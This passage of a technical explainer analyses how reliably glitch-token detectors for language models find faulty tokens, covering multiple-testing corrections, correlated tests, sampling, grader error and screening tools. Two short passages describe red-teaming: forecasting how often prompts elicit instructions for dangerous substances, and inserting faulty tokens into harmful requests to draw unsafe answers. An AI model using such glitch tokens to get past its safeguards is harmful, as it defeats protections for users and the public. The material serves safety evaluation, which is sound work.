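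For the majority rule, Böttcher and colleagues give only a wide range, which would allow up to 300 misses in this example. Counting the passes lowers that limit to 150. A limit of the same form on false alarms, mq/k, follows from Rüger's method for combining statistical tests. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) describes this method as valid under any form of dependence.

Although the ranges overlap, on any given set of results the all-failure rule misses at least as many faulty tokens as the two-of-three rule, which misses at least as many as the any-failure rule. This is because a token that fails all three tests has also failed two, and a token that fails two has also failed at least one.

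If the three tests are independent, the any-failure rule misses 4 faulty tokens, which is near the low end of a range that reaches 100. It misses 100 when all three tests miss the same 100 tokens, so that the second and third add nothing. Similarly, in a small data set on repeated stool tests that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, the first test missed one of ten cancers and the second missed the same one. When tests tend to err together, as two ultrasound markers did in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026), assuming independence makes the any-failure rule look more sensitive than it is and the all-failure rule look less sensitive than it is.

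### Correcting for 100,000 tokens

So far the calculation has covered several tests on one token, but the tool runs those tests on 100,000 tokens. The usual measure of evidence is the p-value, here the probability that a normal token would fail at least as many tests as the token in question did. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis that the token is normal when the p-value is below 0.05. The risk of a false alarm at that threshold is tolerable for one token, but over 99,500 normal tokens it allows nearly 5,000 false alarms.

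The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 5 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole vocabulary at or below 5%.

With five independent tests per token, a normal token fails two or more with probability 0.023, so without the correction the tool flags every token that fails at least two. It misses about 3 faulty tokens and raises about 2,250 false alarms. With the correction, four failures are no longer enough, because their p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁵. The tool now follows the all-failure rule, flagging only tokens that fail all five tests, for which the p-value is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. **The number of misses rises from 3 to 336**, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.03.

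With fewer than five tests, the tool could not flag any token. A normal token fails four out of four tests with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the corrected threshold, so the tool would miss all 500 faulty tokens even if they failed every test.

Correcting for multiple tests can make it impossible for a small laboratory study to detect anything. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* describes a simulation with 50 variables and six samples per group. The smallest p-value possible after the Bonferroni–Holm correction, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, was 0.108, so no variable could reach significance, whatever the data. The problem is milder in genetics. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* concludes that Bonferroni may do little harm with tens of thousands of participants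 but increases the Type II error rate (the miss rate) as the sample gets smaller.

For tokens, the number of tests serves as the sample size. With ten independent tests, the corrected threshold corresponds to seven failures out of ten, and the number of misses falls from 336 to 60.

A team that can accept some false alarms can instead use a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tokens. At a limit of 5%, such a procedure would flag tokens that fail at least four of their five tests. It would miss about 131 faulty tokens, 205 fewer than Bonferroni, and about 3 of the roughly 370 flagged tokens would be false alarms.

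## What a repeated or reworded test adds

The Bonferroni threshold in the example vocabulary is based on counting five failures as five separate pieces of evidence. If the tool runs one prompt five times and gets the same answer every time, a normal token that fails once fails all five tests. The tool then raises 4,975 false alarms, compared with the 0.03 predicted by the formula. Under the any-failure rule, it misses 100 faulty tokens, compared with a predicted 0.2.

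Copying a test is the extreme case. A program can also rerun the same prompt and let the model's answer vary, or it can change the prompt. These two methods add different things.

### Running the same prompt again

A setting called the temperature controls how a program uses the model's probabilities to pick each token of an answer. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable next token. At a temperature T above 0, it picks at random, giving each token v a chance proportional to P(v)^(1/T), where P(v) is the model's probability for v. At T = 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

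Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times to reduce variation in the answers, but they also set the temperature to 0 for all their models, which leaves very little variation to reduce. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues also use temperature 0, with a fixed random seed, and point out that this makes each token's label fully reproducible. But a reproducible label can still be wrong, because a faulty token that passes once under these settings will pass every time.

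Models that run on a company's servers, such as GPT-4, can vary slightly in their output even at temperature 0, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change which of two almost equally probable answers the model gives. Five repeats might therefore catch a few faulty tokens that a single run would miss, but for the rest, the four extra runs add no information.

### Letting the answer vary

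If a model gives a 60% probability to copying a token correctly and 40% to a single wrong token, the token passes every time at temperature 0, even in a thousand runs. It fails two runs in five at temperature 1, and about three in ten at 0.5. Most chat programs sample their answers, so a user could easily run into this fault after the token had passed a test at temperature 0.

Sampling can also hide a fault. If the probabilities were the other way round, the token would fail every run at temperature 0 but only 60% of runs at temperature 1. A rule that flags a token only if it fails all three sampled runs would then catch it 22% of the time. Sampling produces false alarms too. A normal token that the model copies with a probability of 97% has a 46% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs.

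If the program can read the model's probabilities, it often doesn't need to sample. When only one next token counts as correct, a single pass through the model gives that token's exact probability, and one minus that is the probability of failure at temperature 1. Sampling is more useful for closed models and for answers that could be correct in several forms.

Many runs of one prompt give a good estimate of how often the token fails on that prompt, which may be quite different from how often it fails on others. Take a token that fails 60% of runs on average over all reasonable prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts. If the tester uses k prompts and runs each of them n times, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

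(0.09 + 0.15/n) / k

where 0.09 comes from differences between prompts and 0.15 from chance within a prompt. With 100 runs of one prompt, the estimate is typically off by 30 percentage points. Ten runs of each of ten prompts bring the error down to 10 points, and one run of each of 100 prompts brings it down to 5. The model does the same amount of work in all three cases, though someone has to write the extra prompts.

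### Failures that occur only now and then

Let f be the probability that a token fails a single sampled run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of at least one failure, the tester needs this to be 0.05 or less, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

If a token fails 2% of runs, the tester needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. When the failure probability f is small, the number of runs needed is about 3/f. Five passes out of five prove little, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure probability as high as 45%.

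Even with enough runs, counting failures may not identify a faulty token that rarely fails. Normal tokens in the example vocabulary fail 5% of the time, so over 149 runs a normal token would fail about seven times and the faulty one about three. The tester needs to either use a prompt that normal tokens almost never fail or read the answers. A single answer like GPT-4's "jndl" for " davidjl" would be suspicious even in 149 runs, but a single missing space would not.

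Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the same difficulty with dangerous answers. A developer might test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, and users may then send it billions, so a failure too rare for the test set can still happen in use. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad answer, even if it never did so in the test, and call this its elicitation probability. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

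1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a small test set is unlikely to contain the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate by converting each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is.

This means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

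A test of the method used 100,000 generated prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Because the method fits its line to only ten points, the forecast can change a lot with the choice of test prompts.

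A tester could apply this method to tokens by treating a wrong answer as the bad behaviour and a prompt containing the token as the query. A forecast that may be off by up to a factor of ten can't settle a token's failure rate, but it is more informative than "no failures in 1,000 prompts". The forecast applies only to further prompts of the same kind. If every test prompt asks the model to repeat the token, the forecast can't show whether the model misunderstands what the token means.

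### New wordings and new tasks

Tang and colleagues give an example of a fault in meaning. When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, a model described an icon library, the relevant answer. When asked about "fortawesome", a single faulty token, it described a game about building forts. A repetition prompt does not require the model to say what a string refers to, so rewording the prompt, however many times, would not test for this fault.

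GlitchQuiz, the most recent attempt to vary the tests, keeps the three tasks from GlitchHunter and adds more variants of the prompts. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) base it on how people acquire language and report that it finds faulty tokens more comprehensively than earlier detectors.

Tang and colleagues used one GlitchQuiz prompt per task for the ten-model count in *GlitchPatch*. To pass the repetition task, the model must return the token's exact bytes. In the spelling task, it must list the characters in order. In the length task, a program extracts a number from the answer and compares it with the character count. If a token contains only part of a character, the program works with bytes instead.

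The share of tokens that failed at least one task ranged from 11.9% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B, far above the 0.1 to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed. The spelling and length tasks explain only part of the gap, since 9% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary failed the repetition task. Much of the rest probably comes from Land and Bartolo's stricter method, which tested only the tokens that looked least trained and cleared any that reached a probability of 1% on one prompt. Some of the failures may also come from the test settings. Tang and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, too few to spell out a very long string one character at a time, and switched off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped with spelling and counting.

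Two pairs of models in this count share a tokenizer, which allows a rough check of what each extra task adds. The table counts each token once, under the first task it failed.

| First task failed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | 23,464 | 21,740 |
| spelling | 4,846 | 3,439 | 11,688 | 7,820 |
| length | 5,447 | 2,390 | 13,135 | 6,485 |

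The larger model in each pair has only slightly fewer repetition failures (14% fewer for Llama, 7% for Gemma), but less than half as many tokens that fail only the length test (just under half for Gemma). If the length failures came mainly from the tokens, they should fall about as little as the repetition failures do. The larger models probably count better in general, which would mean that many of the smaller models' length failures are false alarms. Larger models may also learn more about the letters in rare tokens, which these counts can't rule out. Still, the pattern is a further reason to doubt that length failures are mostly specific to the token.

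*GlitchPatch* also tests how much the verdict depends on wording. As part of choosing a better way to split each flagged token, Tang and colleagues tried twelve other prompts, four for each task. Some were close to the original wording, while others asked the model to extract the token from a sentence, spell it backwards, name one particular character, or say whether it was longer than another string.

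Qwen3.8-27B failed all twelve prompts on only about 0.1% of its 29,451 flagged tokens. That figure may leave out another 5% that had no alternative split. Even if the model failed all twelve on those too, a rule requiring failure on every prompt would keep only about 1,500 of the flagged tokens and clear the other 28,000.

The 28,000 may still be faulty. A model that knew nothing about a token would have an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the token's length lies between two numbers, and one correct answer is enough to pass under an all-failure rule. But the figure suggests that a sensitivity of 0.8 is too optimistic for prompts like these. If the twelve prompts were independent and equally hard, and 0.1% of flagged tokens failed all of them, flagged tokens would fail each prompt only 56% of the time. If failures tend to occur together, the average failure rate would be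 even lower.

In a later step, Tang and colleagues accepted a replacement for a faulty token only if the model passed seven further prompts covering all three tasks. They then reran the three GlitchQuiz prompts, which word the same tasks differently, with the replacement in place. This found few additional failures. In Qwen3.8-27B, roughly 500 of 26,300 accepted replacements (1.9%) failed at least one of the three prompts.

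### Mild and severe faults

Different prompts can still give overlapping results because some faulty tokens are more broken than others. A token with an almost untrained embedding will fail nearly any test, while one that the model has partly learned may pass several in a row. A faulty token that passes one test is more likely to be a mild case, and so more likely to pass the next.

Suppose half of the 500 faulty tokens in the example vocabulary are severe and fail each test with probability 0.95, while the other half are mild and fail each test with probability 0.65. The average failure probability is still 0.8, and the tests are still independent for any given token.

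| Rule, three tests | Misses if all are alike | Misses in severe half | Misses in mild half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-failure | 4 | 0.03 | 10.7 | 11 |
| Two of three | 52 | 2 | 70 | 72 |
| All-failure | 244 | 36 | 181 | 217 |

Nearly all the misses under the any-failure rule are now mild faults. The all-failure rule misses fewer faulty tokens than before because the severely broken ones reliably fail all three tests, which more than offsets the extra misses in the mild half.

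Real faults probably don't fall into two neat groups. The beta-binomial model allows a whole range of severities. It gives each faulty token its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average failure probability is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two test results is

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

A correlation of 0 means that the tests are independent, and 1 means that the second test always repeats the result of the first. After a faulty token has passed i tests and failed none, it passes the next one with probability

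(β + i) / (α + β + i)

Multiplying these probabilities for i = 0 to m − 1 gives the miss rate of the any-failure rule over m tests. With an average sensitivity of 0.8 and ρ = 0.3, α is about 1.87 and β about 0.47. A faulty token then has a 20% chance of passing the first test. If it passes, it has a 44% chance of passing the second, and if it passes that too, a 57% chance of passing the third. A faulty token that has passed nine tests has an 84% chance of passing the tenth.

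The next table gives the expected misses for three tests at different correlations. The last column shows the effective number of tests, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), the number of independent tests that would estimate the average failure rate equally well.

| Correlation ρ | Any-failure misses | Two-of-three misses | All-failure misses | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 52 | 244 | 3 |
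| 0.14 | 12 | 69 | 219 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 82 | 193 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 92 | 164 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The split into halves has a correlation of 0.14, and its results are close to those in that row. At ρ = 0.3, the any-failure rule needs ten tests to bring the misses down to 4, whereas three independent tests would be enough. The effective number of tests cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at this correlation it stays below 3.4 however many tests the tool runs. The effective number is only a rough guide to misses, which keep falling slowly as tests are added.

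With more tests, the number of faulty tokens missed depends increasingly on the few that hardly ever fail. Ten tests would miss 0.007 faulty tokens if the faults came in the two halves above, and 0.28 under the beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation. The second figure is forty times the first, although the two assumptions give almost the same answer for three tests. If ten of the 500 tokens failed 2% of the time, ten tests would miss about eight of them. A developer who has run only three tests per token cannot reliably tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

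Normal tokens also differ in how often they fail, which can greatly increase false alarms under the all-failure rule. Suppose that one in ten, perhaps the long or foreign strings, fails a test with probability 0.32 and the rest with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.05, but the all-failure rule raises 327 false alarms instead of 12, and the two-of-three rule raises 2,511 instead of 721. A team that picks the all-failure rule for its low number of false alarms should check that number with normal tokens that resemble the faulty ones in length and script, since a sample of common English words would hide the increase.

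Results from *GlitchPatch* allow a rough estimate of the correlation between quite different tasks. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 flagged tokens from each of five models and put them into three kinds of input closer to ordinary use:

- a question about something whose name contains the token, which models answered acceptably 43.7% of the time;
- a sentence to copy word for word, which they copied correctly 39.5% of the time;
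- a piece of code with the token as a variable or function name, which they completed correctly 52.6% of the time.

If the three results were independent, only about 9% of the tokens would pass all three tasks. In fact 29.3% did, since 70.7% failed at least one. Under the beta-binomial model, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, so the three tasks give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

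The correlation is probably lower among truly faulty tokens than in the whole sample. The sample consists of tokens that failed at least one GlitchQuiz task, so it must include some normal tokens, and these would tend to pass all three new tasks, which raises the overall correlation. The 29.3% could therefore be false alarms from GlitchQuiz, or faulty tokens that the new tasks missed. Results for normal tokens on the same three tasks would help to distinguish these cases, but Tang and colleagues do not report them.

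They fed the models the same strings with the faulty tokens split into ordinary ones, wherever they had found a split that worked, and average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. This is close to a control for the failures, because the wording and difficulty of the inputs had not changed. A large part of the original failure must therefore have come from the tokens.

### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that the program grades every answer correctly. Let c be the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and r the share of right answers that it wrongly rejects. A faulty token then fails a test with probability

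pc + (1 − p)r

If the grader marks 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones as wrong, the sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.724. A normal token's probability of failing rises from 0.05 to 0.064. A single test misses 138 faulty tokens instead of 100. If three tests and their grading errors are all independent, the figures change as follows.

| Rule, three tests | Misses, perfect grader | Misses, imperfect grader | False alarms, perfect grader | False alarms, imperfect grader |
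|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-failure | 4 | 11 | 14,191 | 17,907 |
| Two of three | 52 | 93 | 721 | 1,170 |
| All-failure | 244 | 310 | 12 | 26 |

Repeating a test often doesn't reveal grading errors, because the grader accepts the same wrong answer each time. Rumbelow and Watkins ignored capitalization in their first search, so a model that always returned a token in the wrong case would have passed however many times they asked. Tang and colleagues' sentence-copying task ignores differences in white space, so more runs wouldn't catch a model that returns the wrong number of spaces.

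A length test can let a faulty token through even when the grader makes no mistake. If a model answers "6" whenever it can't tell how long a token is, it will be right about every six-character token. Rewording the question may produce another 6. The spelling task is much harder to pass by luck, because the model has to get every character right.

Exact matching can check copying, but not the meaning of an answer. For the questions about names, Tang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judge whether each answer was factually relevant to the thing named. This is a lenient standard, since a relevant answer can still contain errors. People also checked 50 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them on 47 (94%). With a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 1% to 17%.

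The agreement rate also combines the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge missed. The judge rejected 56.3% of the original models' answers to these questions, and disagreements made up 6% of the total. If every disagreement was a wrong answer that the judge accepted, it missed about one wrong answer in ten, the same as the grader in the example. If every disagreement was a right answer that it rejected, it missed none.

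A high agreement rate is even less informative when failures are rarer. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues put faulty tokens into harmful requests and had GPT-5.6-Terra judge whether the models' answers were unsafe. It agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 outputs and rated 23.4% of the original models' answers unsafe. If all seven disagreements were unsafe answers it had rated safe, it would have missed 23% of the unsafe ones.

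To measure how many failures a grader misses, a person has to check answers that the grader accepted, and most of those are right. In the example vocabulary, one test of every token produces 5,375 wrong answers. The imperfect grader accepts about 538 of them, along with nearly 93,000 correct answers. A person who checked 100 accepted answers at random would have a 56% chance of finding no errors, and would need to check about 520 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

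## Faulty tokens that are never tested

Better prompts and a better grader don't help a tool detect a faulty token that it never puts in a prompt. Most tools test only part of the vocabulary because testing all of it is slow. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) needed nearly 60 hours to run all 256,000 tokens of Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, through a set of tasks. Their own tool took just over an hour and a half but missed 38% of the faulty tokens.

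### Why later tests cannot make up for screening

A faulty token reaches the final list only if screening picks it and verification then flags it:

recall = (share of faulty tokens that screening picks) × (share of those picked that verification flags)

Suppose screening picks 2,000 tokens from the example vocabulary, including 450 of the 500 faulty ones. Under the any-failure rule, three independent tests flag 446 of the 450, so recall is 0.9 × 0.992, or 89%. Of the 54 faulty tokens missed, 50 were never tested because screening left them out. Running ten tests instead of three would catch only the other 4.

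Screening tends to pick the most obviously broken tokens, so a team that measured its tests only on those tokens would overestimate how well the tests work on faulty tokens in general. In the version of the vocabulary where half of the faulty tokens are severe and half are mild, suppose screening picks 240 of the 250 severe tokens but only 60 of the 250 mild ones. Three tests under the all-failure rule would flag 74% of the 300 picked tokens, but only 30% of the 200 that screening missed.

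Screening saves time and also reduces false alarms. Only 1,550 of the 2,000 picked tokens are normal, so three tests under the any-failure rule raise about 221 false alarms, compared with 14,191 when the whole vocabulary is tested. A team may find 221 acceptable, and the rule's 54 misses are well below the 244 that the all-failure rule produces on the whole vocabulary. But this estimate of false alarms assumes that the picked normal tokens fail 5% of tests, as other normal tokens do. If they are mostly odd strings that fail 32% of the time, the false alarms rise to about 1,060.

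### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

Land and Bartolo screen tokens without prompting the model. Most of the models they examined have separate input and output embeddings for each token. For these models, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), since untrained tokens tend to have short embeddings.

Other models use the same embedding for both purposes. Training pushes the embeddings of all tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction, so Land and Bartolo take some tokens known to be untrained, average their embeddings into a reference vector u, and measure how far each token's embedding Eᵢ points away from it:

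distance = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A smaller distance makes a token more suspicious. In both cases, the tool then runs its three prompts on the top 2% of the ranking.

They checked how many faulty tokens this cutoff misses on OLMo v1.7 by running the same prompts on the whole vocabulary, apart from tokens that don't fit into a prompt. Testing 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as faulty, and testing only the top 993 confirmed 175. (Their summary table lists 178, the figure for a slightly different ranking.) The cutoff therefore missed 16 of the 191 faulty tokens, or 8.4%, and reduced the number of tokens tested by a factor of fifty. The tool tested fewer than six tokens for each one it confirmed in the top 993, compared with about 3,000 in the remaining 48,582.

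This is a good result for the ranking, but it comes from a single model and measures only the loss from screening. Neither the 191 nor the 175 includes tokens that pass the prompts but are faulty in use.

Land and Bartolo's results show that the loss can be larger in other models. They compared several versions of the ranking, testing the top 2% each time. In Mistral 7B v0.3, they confirmed 53 faulty tokens with the input-embedding ranking and 63 with a ranking by distance from untrained tokens. The first ranking therefore missed at least 10 faulty tokens and found at most 84% of them. In Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 tokens with the standard ranking and 3,310 with a variant, so the standard one missed at least 149. No version was consistently better than the others.

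A fixed 2% cutoff is also too small for a vocabulary with many faulty tokens. In Qwen1.5 32B, the prompts confirmed that 83% of the tested tokens were faulty, so testing probably stopped while faulty tokens were still common. A tool could instead keep moving down the ranking until, say, 500 tokens in a row are normal.

The choice of ranking also depends on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo applied no weight decay to its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to rank its tokens by output embeddings instead. A team that doesn't know these training details may choose a ranking that works badly for its model.

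### Testing a sample from each cluster

Land and Bartolo's screening looks at each token separately, while GlitchHunter, the tool from Li and colleagues, relies on the tendency of faulty tokens to have similar embeddings. It works in rounds:

1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours by embedding.
2. Split the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected groups.
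3. Test a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster.
4. Keep every cluster in which at least one tested token is faulty, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat with the remaining tokens until a round discards nothing.

(The published pseudocode keeps a cluster if its share of faulty tokens is at least 0, which would keep every cluster. The text says that the share must exceed the threshold, and this is presumably the rule they used.)

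Take a cluster of 40 tokens, 4 of them faulty. The tool tests 2, and the chance that both are normal is

(36/40) × (35/39) = 0.81

So the tool has an 81% chance of discarding the cluster, including all 4 faulty tokens, even if the test is perfect. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 4, it would have to test 21 of the 40 tokens.

The risk depends on the share of faulty tokens and the size of the cluster. If 36 of the 40 tokens were faulty, the tool would discard the cluster less than 1% of the time. In a cluster of 400 tokens with 40 faulty ones, the share is still one in ten, but the tool tests 20 tokens and has only a 12% chance of finding no faulty ones. Faulty tokens are therefore most likely to be missed in small clusters of mostly normal tokens.

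Repeating the procedure adds to this risk. The tool stops only after a round in which every cluster survives, so a cluster with few faulty tokens may have to survive several draws. If its contents stayed the same, the 40-token cluster would have a 3.7% chance of surviving two rounds.

Li and colleagues compared GlitchHunter with a full test of the vocabulary on eight open models. GlitchHunter processed an average of 0.54 million tokens of text per model, compared with 2.03 million for the full test. Its recall averaged 63.20%, ranging from 44.68% on ChatGLM-6B to 79.83% on Vicuna-13B. GlitchHunter's run times in their table average about 83 minutes (the paper gives the average as 73), compared with 365 minutes for the full test.

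Precision was 100% on seven of the eight models. This is surprising, because one faulty token in the sample is enough to keep a whole cluster, including its normal members. The tool may test the surviving tokens one by one at the end, although the pseudocode has no such step. That check would remove the false alarms but couldn't recover faulty tokens from the discarded clusters.

### Predicting faults from the model's internal activity

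GlitchProber, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, tests a random 10% of the vocabulary with a repetition prompt and labels each token faulty or normal. It also records the model's internal activity on each prompt, in selected layers towards the output end, and condenses the recording to 75 numbers. It then uses these labelled examples to train a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell faulty tokens from normal ones.

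For each of the other tokens, the model reads the prompt once without writing an answer, and the classifier predicts whether the token is faulty. The tool runs the repetition test to confirm each "faulty" prediction, but clears tokens predicted to be normal without testing them.

The repetition test therefore removes normal tokens that the classifier wrongly flags, which gives the tool a precision of 100%, but it is not run on faulty tokens that the classifier labels normal. When Zhang and colleagues ran the tool without this test, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was much lower. All of the difference must come from precision, because a test that only removes tokens from the list cannot raise recall.

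The table gives their results on five models. For most models, the second column is calculated from the recall figures.

| Model | Faulty tokens in full test | Found by GlitchHunter | Found by GlitchProber | Minutes: full test / GlitchHunter / GlitchProber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6,425 | 1,955 | 4,446 | 620 / 74 / 62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | about 2,800 | 1,233 | 1,873 | 651 / 64 / 43 |
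| Qwen-7B-Chat | about 30,700 | 4,031 | 19,366 | 2,228 / 721 / 93 |
| Gemma-2b-it | about 28,000 | 3,240 | 17,387 | 3,575 / 681 / 97 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | about 8,100 | 2,662 | 4,900 | 974 / 825 / 141 |

GlitchProber's recall averaged 64.47% over the five models, and GlitchHunter's averaged 26.52%. In total, GlitchProber missed about 28,000 of 76,000 faulty tokens. It took about 7 hours for all five models, compared with 134 hours for the full test, though part of the saving comes from running one task per token instead of several.

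GlitchHunter's recall on Llama-2-7B-chat was 65% in Li and colleagues' own evaluation but 30% in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, even though it found more faulty tokens in the latter (1,955 against about 1,494). Recall was lower because Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 faulty tokens in the model, while Li and colleagues counted only about 2,300.

Nearly 86% of the faulty tokens that GlitchProber missed in Llama 2 were words. Li and colleagues found that only 20% of the faulty tokens in the same model were made of common words. The two teams used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GlitchProber mainly misses tokens that look ordinary. These may also be the faulty tokens users are most likely to type.

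Directly testing a larger share of the vocabulary raises recall. On Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues report recall of 69% when the tool tests 10% of the tokens, 75% at 30% and 78% at 70%. The last figure is oddly low, because direct tests of 70% of the vocabulary should alone find about 70% of the faulty tokens. The classifier would then have found only 27% of the rest, compared with 66% when the tool tests 10% of the tokens. More training data should not make the classifier so much worse, so the figures for high sampling rates probably leave out some of the tokens that the direct tests found.

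### Searching for uncertainty

GlitchMiner, from Wu and colleagues, looks for tokens that make the model unsure what to write next. It measures this uncertainty by entropy:

H(t) = −sum over v in V of P(v | h(t)) · log P(v | h(t))

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.7 if two tokens are equally likely, and 4.6 if a hundred are.

Calculating the entropy for every token would take as many runs of the model as testing every token. GlitchMiner therefore starts from one token c, by default the one with the shortest embedding, and works out how the entropy would change if c's embedding moved slightly in any direction. This is the gradient ∇H(c), and it gives an estimate for any nearby token t:

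H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e꜀)

where eₜ and e꜀ are the embeddings of t and c. The tool makes this estimate for the 32 nearest tokens, verifies the 8 with the highest values, and continues from whichever of those 8 has the highest actual entropy. Wu and colleagues found that larger neighbourhoods usually led to fewer finds, because the estimate gets worse with distance.

The tool marks every token it has verified, whether it passed or failed, and never tests it again. This doesn't change the results as long as the prompts stay the same and the model always gives the same answer. But someone who later adds a prompt has to retest the tokens that passed, as well as test the ones that were never tested.

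Wu and colleagues gave each tool a fixed number of candidates and counted how many were faulty by their definition. On Llama-2-7B-chat, GlitchMiner found 532 faulty tokens in 2,000 candidates, while Land and Bartolo's embedding ranking found 186. At least 346 faulty tokens were therefore outside the ranking's first 2,000, which make up 6% of this vocabulary. The ranking's recall was at most 35%, compared with 91.6% on OLMo. The two figures come from different models and use different definitions of a faulty token. Land and Bartolo's definition is narrower, and the tokens that meet it are mostly badly under-trained, which makes them easy to spot from their embeddings. The ranking is likely to miss more tokens when the definition also covers mild faults.

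GlitchMiner's best result is on Llama 2. Over all ten models, GlitchMiner found 10.7% more faulty tokens than the embedding ranking in 2,000 candidates, or 6.9% more without Llama 2. GlitchHunter found an average of 83 per model, though it is designed to return clusters rather than a ranked list. The next table splits the results for five models into the first and second thousand candidates.

| Model | Embedding ranking: first 1,000 | Embedding ranking: next 1,000 | GlitchMiner: first 1,000 | GlitchMiner: next 1,000 |
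|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 | 86 | 319 | 213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 664 | 271 | 568 | 596 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | 893 | 1,000 | 839 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 393 | 103 | 396 | 120 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 110 | 20 | 219 | 83 |

The embedding ranking did better on the first thousand for Llama 3.1 and on the full two thousand for Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.1, GlitchMiner found more faulty tokens in the second thousand than in the first, so it probably stopped with many still to find. Wu and colleagues report counts, not recall, so their results don't show how many faulty tokens a tool left untested, though a high yield near the end of a search shows that it ended too early.

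Ranking tokens by entropy can also miss those that the model gets wrong with confidence. Suppose a model is tested on a token and gives 99% of the probability to one wrong answer and 1% to the right one. The token fails, but its entropy is only 0.06. For another token, the model gives 60% to the right answer and spreads the rest evenly over a hundred others. That token passes at temperature 0, with an entropy of 2.5. GlitchMiner would test the second token long before the first. Wu and colleagues show that faulty tokens have higher entropy than normal ones on average in all ten models, but a minority could still be confident errors. ChatGPT may have made such an error when it answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

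A tester could verify every token that either method picks. A faulty token would then go untested only if neither method picked it, so a confident error with a short embedding would still be tested. The gain depends on how much the two lists overlap, which the published counts do not show.

### Screening closed models

All of these methods need the model's weights. For closed models, Land and Bartolo used what they knew about the tokenizer. They searched Claude 2's vocabulary for long tokens that are part of even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC", because byte-pair encoding leaves such fragments behind. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they took candidate tokens from open models that share the tokenizer.

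A list of faulty tokens made on one model can miss a large share of those in another. Li and colleagues found only 1,070 faulty tokens common to Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, which have the same tokenizer. Their recall figures imply that the larger model has about 2,200 in total, so a list made on the smaller model would cover just under half of them.

*AnomaLLMy* searches for low-confidence predictions without needing the model's weights. Testing GPT-4's whole vocabulary at one request per token would take about 100,000 requests, each with a very short answer. The method is likely to miss confident errors, as GlitchMiner does, and it works only if the company's interface gives some measure of the model's confidence.

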